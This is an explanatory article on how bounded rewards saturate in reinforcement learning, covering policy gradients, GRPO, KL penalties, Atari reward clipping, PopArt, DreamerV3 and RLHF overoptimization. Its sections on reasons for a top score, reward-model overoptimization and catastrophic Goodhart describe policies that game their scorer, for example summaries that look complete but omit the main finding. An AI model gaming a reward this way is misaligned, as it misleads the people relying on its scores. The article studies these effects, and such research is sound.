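# What happens in reinforcement learning when a bounded reward saturates at its ceiling

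## Rewards, ceilings and what a policy learns from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model improves by trial and error. The model produces an output, a scorer gives the output a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The scorer can be a program that checks answers, a set of software tests, a neural network trained on human preferences, or another language model acting as a judge.

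Many rewards are bounded, meaning they have a highest possible value, called the ceiling. An answer checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a judge may use a scale that ends at 10. An untrained model seldom reaches the ceiling. A model that trains well reaches it more often, and the reward is saturated when most of the model's outputs score at or near the ceiling. Training then behaves quite differently from how it did earlier in the run, and much of the difference follows from a short piece of algebra about averages.

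### One prompt, eight attempts

Suppose a language model in training is given the prompt "What is 17 × 6?". The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An output here is a whole text, perhaps some working followed by a number. An output sampled from the policy during training is called a rollout. The scorer compares the rollout's final number with 102 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

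Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for a prompt, six right with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. Training compares each reward with a baseline, most simply the average reward, which is 0.75 here. The difference, called the advantage, is +0.25 for each right answer and −0.75 for each wrong one. The update makes the six right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, and each wrong answer carries three times the weight of a right one. If all eight had been right, the average would have been 1, every advantage would have been zero, and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

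### The policy gradient

A policy has adjustable parameters, billions of them in a large language model. For any output y there is a direction in which to change the parameters so that the logarithm of its probability, log π(y), rises fastest. That direction is the gradient ∇log π(y). The policy gradient is the average of these directions over the policy's own outputs, each weighted by its advantage:

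g = E[ (r(y) − b) · ∇log π(y) ]

Here r(y) is the reward, b is the baseline and E is the average over outputs sampled from the policy. Training estimates g from a batch of rollouts and takes a small step along it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the formula to REINFORCE, an early algorithm that multiplied the reward minus a baseline by a term linking the output to the parameters that produced it.

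The baseline steadies the estimate without changing what it estimates. To see why, average ∇log π(y) on its own. The average is the sum over all outputs of π(y) · ∇log π(y), which equals the sum of ∇π(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. A constant times zero is zero, and b drops out. (When the baseline is the average of a group that includes the rollout itself, it does depend slightly on that rollout. The only effect on the expected gradient is to shrink it by a constant factor, 7/8 for eight rollouts, which the step size can absorb.)

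The policy gradient therefore depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward leaves g unchanged. If every output gets the same high reward, the policy learns nothing from it.

### How large the gradient can be

Because any constant will do as a baseline, let b be the mean reward m. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality now puts a limit on g. It holds that the average of a product is never larger than the root of the average square of one factor times the root of the average square of the other. For a single parameter, with h(y) as the derivative of log π(y) with respect to that parameter, this gives

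|g| ≤ √E[(r − m)²] · √E[h²]

The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward. The second is the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to that parameter and does not involve the reward. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) prove the bound in this form in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. With many prompts, the first factor becomes the square root of the average reward variance across prompts. This first factor is the one that matters for saturation, but the paper focuses on the second, using it to explain why training concentrates its changes in a small share of the parameters.

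In principle, the second factor could grow as the first shrinks and keep the gradient from vanishing. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) rules this out by assuming that the gradient of the log-probability of any single token (the word fragment a language model writes at each step) has length at most B. For an output of T tokens and a right-or-wrong reward, the policy gradient then has length at most 2BT · √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer. B and T stay fixed, so the bound goes to zero as p goes to 1.

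The inequality guarantees a small gradient when the spread is small, but the gradient can also be small when the spread is large. In either case, the gradient may not point towards better outputs.

### What a ceiling does to the spread

Now let the reward lie between 0 and 1. For any number in that range the square is no larger than the number itself, so the average of r² is at most m. The variance is the average of r² minus m². Therefore

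variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

with equality when every reward is either 0 or 1. For a scale from a to c the same reasoning gives (c − m)(m − a).

| Mean reward m | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.032 |

As the mean of a bounded reward approaches its ceiling, the variance must approach zero, and so must the gradient. This holds for any scorer, prompt or policy, because few outputs can score much less than 1 when the average is 0.99. The standard deviation can shrink more slowly than the distance to the ceiling, though. Raising the mean from 0.9 to 0.99 removes nine tenths of the remaining distance but reduces the largest possible standard deviation by only about two thirds.

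The table shows the most favourable case, and graded scores usually vary less than the bound allows. Suppose a judge scores outputs from 1 to 10 and gives half of them a 9 and half a 10. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores have a mean of about 0.94 and a standard deviation of about 0.06, while the bound allows up to 0.23 at that mean.

With an unbounded reward, a high mean does not force the spread to shrink. If a network scores outputs on an open-ended scale, the mean can climb from 5 to 50 while the spread stays at 2, and the bound on the gradient is the same at the end as at the start. The spread can still collapse for other reasons, for instance because the policy now produces nearly the same text every time.

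Multiplying a bounded reward by ten does not help much either. It multiplies the standard deviation by ten for saturated and unsaturated prompts alike, so it amounts to a larger step size.

### Flat rewards away from the ceiling

A small spread in rewards can also produce small gradients away from the ceiling, and researchers first documented this in language models at the low end of the reward scale. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its reward is small, however far the mean is from the best possible value. Unlike the bound above, theirs contains the standard deviation to the power 2/3, the length of the output, and a factor for how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its parameters.

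They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks, using the language models GPT-2 and T5. Three of the seven datasets had a considerable number of prompts on which nearly all outputs earned about the same poor reward. Reinforcement learning hardly raised the reward on those prompts. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not fix this. Neither did the standard optimizer, Adam, which rescales updates automatically. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards vary little still contributes little compared with the others. A short round of supervised training beforehand, in which the model imitates good answers, did help. On some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them.

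*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, bears more directly on ceilings. It studies reward models, the networks that learn to score outputs from human or AI preferences. Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, which measures how often they put two outputs in the right order but ignores how far apart the scores are. The paper proves that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on that time is ten times as high. The policy cannot quickly leave the flat region because the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient.

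In the experiment, one strong reward model stood in for the true quality of an output. The team trained five ordinary reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate. The sixth model's variance on the starting policy was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved in true quality much more slowly under the sixth model than under the less accurate ones. Across all the scorers, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.76. There were only seven scorers, one of them built to be extreme, so the negative correlation should not be taken as a general law. The positive correlation looks solid, since theory predicts it. A ceiling has roughly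 the same effect on the scores of good outputs as this squeezing, except that a real ceiling often makes them equal.

### GRPO

Most of the recent evidence on saturation comes from one family of algorithms, which began with *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), obtains the baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does away with that network. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts (64 in the original paper), scores them, and gives rollout i the advantage

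Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the example with six right answers out of eight, the group's standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become +0.58 for the right answers and −1.73 for the wrong ones. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. GRPO also keeps PPO's safeguard of cutting the gradient to zero for any token whose probability has already moved more than a set fraction in the intended direction.

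For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes only part of the shrinkage, even though it stretches every mixed group to the same spread. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if k of G rollouts are right, the update equals exactly √(k(G − k))/G times a contrast, the average log-probability gradient of the right rollouts minus that of the wrong ones. The multiplier is the group's standard deviation. For eight rollouts it is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when seven are right, and zero when all eight are. Without the division, the multiplier would be the square of this, 0.25 and 0.11 in the first two cases. So GRPO slows the decline near the ceiling but does not stop it. With graded rewards, the division can turn a gap of 0.01 between two scores into advantages as large as those between right and wrong.

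### The KL penalty

Many training runs combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's outputs y. Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty's strength. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and prevents collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

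With the penalty in place the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each output its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all probability on whatever scores highest, and would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

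The closed form limits how far a bounded reward can move the policy. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the reward can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model answers 17 × 6 correctly 75% of the time and β is 0.5. The factor is then about 7.4, and the best policy is right about 96% of the time. Higher accuracy would increase the KL penalty by more than it increased the expected reward. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and the best policy is almost always right. An unbounded reward has no such limit, so a high enough score can make an output likely even if the reference model gives it a very low probability.

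The penalized optimum also keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities between any two outputs with the same reward. If a clear solution and a rambling one both score 1, the clear one is no more likely relative to the rambling one than it was in the reference model. Without a penalty, any division of probability among the top-scoring outputs is optimal. Ties for the top score, which are rare on a finely graded scale with no upper limit, are routine under a ceiling.

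When every rollout scores 1, the reward contributes no gradient, but a KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many training runs for reasoning now omit this penalty.

### Three reasons for a top score

Everything so far applies whether or not the outputs at the ceiling are good. Scores reach the ceiling for at least three reasons, and each needs a different response.

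A reward may reach its ceiling because the policy has solved the task. For example, a model trained to summarize reports may score 10 on a judge's scale of 1 to 10 because its summaries are accurate and complete. Even then, the policy may still fail occasionally. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) define a problem as saturated when the policy's chance of answering it correctly is close to 1, and note that failures on such problems still exist but seldom turn up in a sample. When they drew 128 answers from a small reasoning model to each of 7,500 training problems, 2,147 problems had between one and seven wrong answers. A group of 16 rollouts on one of these problems would often have included no wrong answers.

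The scale may be too coarse. The summaries all meet the judge's description of a 10, yet a careful reader would find some much better than others. These differences are worth training on, but they don't affect the reward. Right-or-wrong checkers are the extreme case, since they give a sound derivation and a lucky correct guess the same reward of 1.

Alternatively, the outputs may score highly by exploiting flaws in the scorer, which is called reward hacking. For example, a judge might give 10 to summaries that have confident headings and seem complete but omit the report's main finding. In 2025 experiments by Razin and colleagues, when policies trained for long enough on an imperfect reward model, their true quality levelled off and in some cases fell.

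The reward curve, which plots mean reward over training, looks the same in all of these cases. It rises and flattens near the ceiling, while the spread of rewards shrinks and the gradient fades. The reward enters the policy gradient only as a number for each output, so two scorers that assign the same numbers produce the same updates, however those numbers were determined. Distinguishing the cases takes information from outside the training loop, such as scores from a separate scorer not used in training or judgments from people who read the outputs. The cases can also occur together in a single run, where a mean reward of 0.97 can combine prompts the policy solved with prompts on which it hacked the reward.

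The difference matters most if training continues. On a solved task, little is lost except computing time. Under a coarse scale, the policy can drift between better and worse outputs because both get the same reward. With a fooled scorer, faulty outputs already get the maximum reward, so further training on that reward does not push the policy away from them.

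## Atari games: rewards clipped to plus or minus one

An early and much-copied reward ceiling came from DQN (deep Q-network), a program that a group at DeepMind designed to learn many video games without retuning. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari 2600 games with the same network design and settings. The natural reward in such a game is the change in score at each step. During training, the group replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1, and left zeros alone. They tested the agent on the real scores. The 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which is equivalent when scores are whole numbers.

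### One learning rate for every game

DQN does not adjust the probabilities of its actions directly, as the policy gradient does. Its network predicts the return of each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from some random moves for exploration. Training compares each prediction with a target,

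target = reward + γ · (highest prediction for the next state)

and shifts the network's parameters in proportion to the error. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. If one game pays a thousand times as many points as another, its errors are roughly a thousand times as large, and no single learning rate suits both. On Atari the highest possible scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

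The mismatch is worse inside the network. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to every layer below the last, because the error and the last layer's weights both grow with the targets. They also measured the gradients of an improved version of DQN on 57 games. Without clipping, the typical gradient length varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games. Clipping reduced this to almost four, a small enough range for one learning rate to work tolerably well.

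### What the ceiling hides

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. Suppose a game has coins worth 10 points and chests worth 400, and clipping reduces each to 1. From some position the agent can go left and collect ten coins, one every ten steps, or go right and reach a single chest after a hundred steps.

| | Ten coins | One chest |
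|---|---|---|
| Points | 100 | 400 |
| Discounted return in points (γ = 0.99) | 60 | 146 |
| Sum of clipped rewards | 10 | 1 |
| Discounted return after clipping | 6.0 | 0.37 |

The chest is worth more points than the coins, even after discounting. After clipping, the coins are worth about 16 times as much as the chest, so an agent that learns the clipped game perfectly will go left for the coins. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe clipping as optimizing the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. Clipping does no harm in Pong, where every reward is already between −1 and 1.

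The ceiling in this example applies to each step, so the total over a game can keep growing, and an eleventh coin adds another 1. A language model that answers "What is 17 × 6?" can get only a single reward of 1. Discounting does limit the return of a clipped game to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, but an agent would have to score at every step to reach that limit. A coin every ten steps forever is worth only about 9.5. Returns therefore still differ between good and bad play, and the learning signal need not fade as it does when the average of a single bounded reward nears its maximum. Clipping instead causes unequal events in Atari games to earn the same reward.

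In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) imagine a version of Bowling that consists of a single throw, with the number of fallen pins as the reward. Clipping makes the reward 1 whenever at least one pin falls, so a strike earns no more than a single pin, and any policy that always knocks over at least one pin is optimal.

### PopArt: rescaling the targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping but keep the single learning rate. Their method, PopArt, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the network's learning targets. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. To recover a prediction in points, the agent multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

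μ and σ keep changing, which would alter the values that the network's outputs stand for. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 10, and the network outputs 2 for some action, which stands for 20 points. Then the agent meets a much larger target, and μ rises to 10 and σ to 40. The same output would now stand for 90 points, although the agent has learned nothing new about that action. PopArt prevents this by correcting the network's last layer whenever μ and σ change. It multiplies that layer's weights by σ/σ_new and changes its constant term from b to (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new. The output becomes 0.25, which still stands for 40 × 0.25 + 10 = 20 points. The correction is exact for every input. The ordinary learning step comes afterwards, so a sudden large target has already widened the scale before the network learns from it. When each new target counts for one part in 10,000 of the running averages, the rescaled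 target always stays between −100 and 100, however large the original.

Across 57 games, PopArt without clipping did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32. The median difference, on a scale set by human and random play, was only +0.4%, and the mean difference was +34%. These averages hide very large changes in both directions:

| Game | Clipped rewards | PopArt, no clipping | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
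| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man the agent can eat pellets worth a few points or, at certain times, ghosts worth up to 1,600. As in the coin-and-chest example, clipping made these rewards equal, and the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike. The PopArt agent, which trained on unclipped rewards, learned to chase the ghosts, and its score rose by more than 80%.

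In Time Pilot, the clipped agent did better. The PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this in part to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents look ahead only a dozen seconds or so. Clipping happened to compensate for this. In Star Gunner, the PopArt agent scored below the 664 points of random play, which looks more like failed learning than a different choice of targets. The case against clipping therefore rests mainly on the fact that it changes the task, and much less on average scores, since the median hardly changed.

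### Compressing the total

Pohlen and colleagues also kept the original rewards, but squeezed the predicted returns with a fixed function:

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This turns 10 into about 2.4 and 400 into about 23, so the chest is now worth about ten times as much as the coin instead of forty. The function keeps rising without a ceiling, so two different rewards never become equal.

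To build a target, the algorithm undoes the compression on its prediction for the next state, which gives a value in points. It then discounts that value, adds the reward, and compresses the result, so all the addition happens in points. If the algorithm compressed each reward separately, forty coins would add up to about 97 and a chest would count as 23, although both are worth 400 points.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a game without chance, the best policy stays the same when values are transformed by any strictly increasing function. In a game with chance, the best policy may change because the network averages compressed values. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 100 points and an even chance of 250 or nothing. The gamble is worth 125 points on average, but after compression it is worth about 8.7 and the certain 100 about 10, so the agent turns the gamble down. For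 games with chance, their proof that learning converges to a single solution requires a discount factor below about 0.02. They trained with 0.999, which the proof does not cover.

The full system still beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games, using the same settings for every game. In Bowling, a smaller version scored 216, against 161 for the average human and 30 for Rainbow, an earlier descendant of DQN that clipped its rewards. The system also learned from recordings of an expert player and had an extra term in its loss to keep training stable, so not all of this is due to the transform. In a test on six games, removing only the transform made results significantly worse, as did replacing it with PopArt. The team suspects PopArt did worse because the expert recordings supplied very large rewards before its running averages had time to adjust.

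### DreamerV3

Reward clipping in Atari research is now mostly historical, and to some extent the benchmark is too. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports a general sense among researchers that Atari is exhausted as a benchmark. It also points out that clipping makes even the reward only partly observable, because gains of 1 point and 1,000 points both become a reward of 1. Textbooks still teach the technique. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says clipping is often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, but is not the same as optimizing the original score.

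DreamerV3 is a more recent answer to the problem of reward scale. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including the 57 Atari games. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined sequences of events. Its critic network predicts returns, and its actor network chooses actions. The scale of the rewards can disrupt both networks, and DreamerV3 corrects for it differently in each.

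For predictions the remedy is a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 10 into 2.4 and 400 into 6.0, and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. DreamerV3 applies it directly to numerical observations. For rewards and returns, it uses the inverse function to space bins close together near zero and far apart at the ends, and the network assigns a probability to each bin. The size of the gradient then depends on these probabilities, not on the bins' values. The prediction is the average of the bin values in original units, weighted by probability, so a gamble keeps its true mean, which it doesn't under Pohlen's function. The outermost bins are at about plus and minus 485 million, far beyond any Atari score. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists symlog's advantages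 over older methods: it doesn't cut off large targets, doesn't make the targets drift as running statistics do, and doesn't need a PopArt-style correction of the weights.

The actor learns by the policy gradient, so the size of its advantages matters directly. It also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, and that bonus must neither drown out the rewards nor vanish beside them. DreamerV3 therefore divides each advantage by

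max(1, S)

where S is the distance between the 5th and the 95th percentile of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. The percentiles keep a few freak episodes from setting the scale. If returns run from 0 to 5,000, the division brings them down to a range of about 1.

The lower limit of 1 matters when returns hardly differ. Suppose a game gives a reward only once in many thousands of steps. Nearly every true return in a batch is then zero, and the estimates differ only because of the critic's errors, perhaps by 0.02. Dividing by 0.02 would multiply those errors by 50. The actor would then learn from noise that outweighs the bonus for variety, and exploration would stall. With the limit, the divisor is never below 1, so division can shrink advantages but never enlarge them. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the technique lower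 bounded percentile scaling and gives the same reason for the bound. GRPO has no such limit when it divides by a group's standard deviation.

Under the same rule, if a saturated reward put all returns between 0.97 and 1, the limit would keep the gap of 0.03 from being magnified, but it would also do so when the gap reflected a real difference in quality. The limit's effect also depends on the unit of reward. If the same task is scored out of 100, the gap becomes 3, which is above the limit, so the division scales it to the full range instead of leaving it at 0.03. A designer who relies on the limit therefore has to choose a unit in which a difference of 1 is meaningful.

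Hafner and colleagues removed their techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that return normalization mattered second most, though each technique was critical on only some tasks. TD-MPC2, a rival system for controlling simulated robots, also adopted the percentile scaling. In October 2026, *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* built on DreamerV3 and kept its return normalization, but changed which returns count towards the statistics.

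### When size is the point

Whether clipping misstates the goal depends on what the large rewards represent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), whose theorems concern reward models with extreme errors, contrasts Atari with stock trading. Atari agents often don't need the exact points. A trading agent's goal is profit, and a few extreme days can determine the total. If clipping limits profits to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

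Suppose a reckless strategy gains $1,000 a day on 99 days out of 100 and loses $500,000 on the other day. A cautious strategy gains $1,000 a day on 60 days and loses $1,000 a day on the other 40.

| Average per day | Reckless | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Actual profit | −4.01 | +0.20 |
| Profit clipped to ±1 | +0.98 | +0.20 |
| Profit after Pohlen's function | +0.16 | +0.08 |

Clipping makes the ruinous strategy look almost five times as good as the sound one. Pohlen's function has no ceiling, but applied to each day as a separate one-step game, it still ranks the ruinous strategy higher because it shrinks the one large loss far more than the many small gains. PopArt's rescaling would keep the true order, since dividing every result by the same number doesn't change which strategy has the higher average.

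## Chatbots trained on preference scores, with and without an upper limit

Atari games come with a score, which clipping limits, but developers who want a chatbot to give better answers have to build a score themselves. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to score highly under that model. This score has no upper limit. Researchers can use it as it is or compress it below a ceiling, so chatbots are the best available test of bounded against unbounded rewards.

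### A score made from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise contests into ratings. Each response y gets a score r(y), and the probability that a person prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero, so two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that only differences between scores have meaning.

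The score has no upper limit, even though the probability predicted from it cannot exceed 1. A response needs a lead of 2.2 points for a 90% predicted chance of winning, 4.6 points for 99% and 6.9 points for 99.9%, and each additional 9 in the percentage requires another 2.3 points. Training minimizes −log σ(lead) on the pairs that people judged, and this quantity keeps falling as the lead grows. If the data always favour one response over another, no finite lead minimizes it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this drift of the predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty that restrains the growth of the lead.

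### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens next in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

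The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β_g · log d)

where α and β_g are constants fitted to the data (β_g has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β_g − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β_g, so their peaks came later and higher. The formula can't hold right at the start, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted the rest of the curve well.

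They also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the gold score followed d · (α − β_g · d), with its own constants. The team chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000.

Some of the gap between the proxy score and the gold score can arise without any particular flaw in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. For the gold score to fall as the proxy score rises, the errors must be related to quality or have a different distribution.

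A later experiment, discussed below, shows how errors and quality can become related. A model asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas praised Caribbean beaches, snorkelling and spa services at length and never gave a price. Detail and enthusiasm often accompany good answers in ordinary data, so a reward model learns to score them highly. A policy can keep adding both after they stop being useful, and if the score has no upper limit, it can keep rising as the policy does so.

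More comparison data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive that the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization has nothing reliable left to work with. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by a factor of only 1.4. The measured peaks fitted it closely, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The tests reweighted or selected responses from a fixed policy and did not train a new one.

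### How far a bounded reward can move the policy

Under a KL penalty of strength β, as the closed-form optimum showed, a reward between 0 and 1 can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most exp(1/β). The same factor limits how much any single output's probability can grow. The optimum multiplies that probability by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(1/β), and Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, is at least 1. Therefore

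π*(y) ≤ exp(1/β) · π_ref(y)

By the same reasoning, no output's probability can fall by more than this factor. The factor is exp(R/β) for rewards between 0 and R (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*).

| KL penalty β | Largest possible factor exp(1/β) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 490 million |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10^86 |

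Suppose the reference model produces a piece of persuasive nonsense once in a million responses. With β = 1 and a reward between 0 and 1, the best policy produces it at most 2.7 times in a million. With β = 0.1, the best policy could produce it about 2% of the time, if the nonsense scored 1 and everything else 0. Without the ceiling, the nonsense could score 20 while everything else scores 0. At β = 1, the factor exp(20) is then about 490 million, and the best policy produces the nonsense 99.8% of the time.

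The limit on how much an output's probability can grow tightens as the reward saturates. Because the exponential function curves upwards, Z is at least exp(m/β), where m is the reference model's mean reward. The probability of any output, whether good or bad, can therefore grow by a factor of at most exp((1 − m)/β). At β = 0.1 and a mean reward of 0.9, this lowers the maximum factor from 22,000 to 2.7.

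All of this assumes one reward for the whole response. If every token earned its own reward between 0 and 1, the total could be as large as the number of tokens. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives the corresponding factor for text generation as exp(H/β), where H is the number of steps. For a long response, this is so large that it is hardly a limit. Liu adds that the argument fails when chance, as well as the policy, determines what happens next.

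### Rare outputs with enormous scores

If the reward has no ceiling, the KL penalty may fail to restrain the policy even when the KL divergence stays tiny. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

The construction takes all outputs that score above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for some constant c. Because each of these outputs scores at least t, the mean reward rises by about c or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability grew. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

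To see the size of the effect, suppose the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, and let c be 10. For comparison, the last row of the table uses an exponential tail, where that chance is e^(−t).

| Tail | Threshold t | Original chance | New chance | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, 1/t³ | 1,000 | 10^−9 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy, 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 |
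| Light, e^(−t) | 1,000 | e^−1000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 |

In the second row, the policy behaves like the reference model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and gains as much reward as in the first row, with a five-hundredth of the penalty. Raising c increases the reward without limit. If true quality has light tails and the reward's heavy tail comes from errors, the policy's average quality stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

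The theorem needs a heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, but it doesn't need errors to be independent of quality. To apply it to language models, the paper also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the chosen tokens fully determine that text, both of which fit RLHF. The paper's reassuring result is that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit when errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

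The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training finds them. According to the paper, they are only one family among many that score well.

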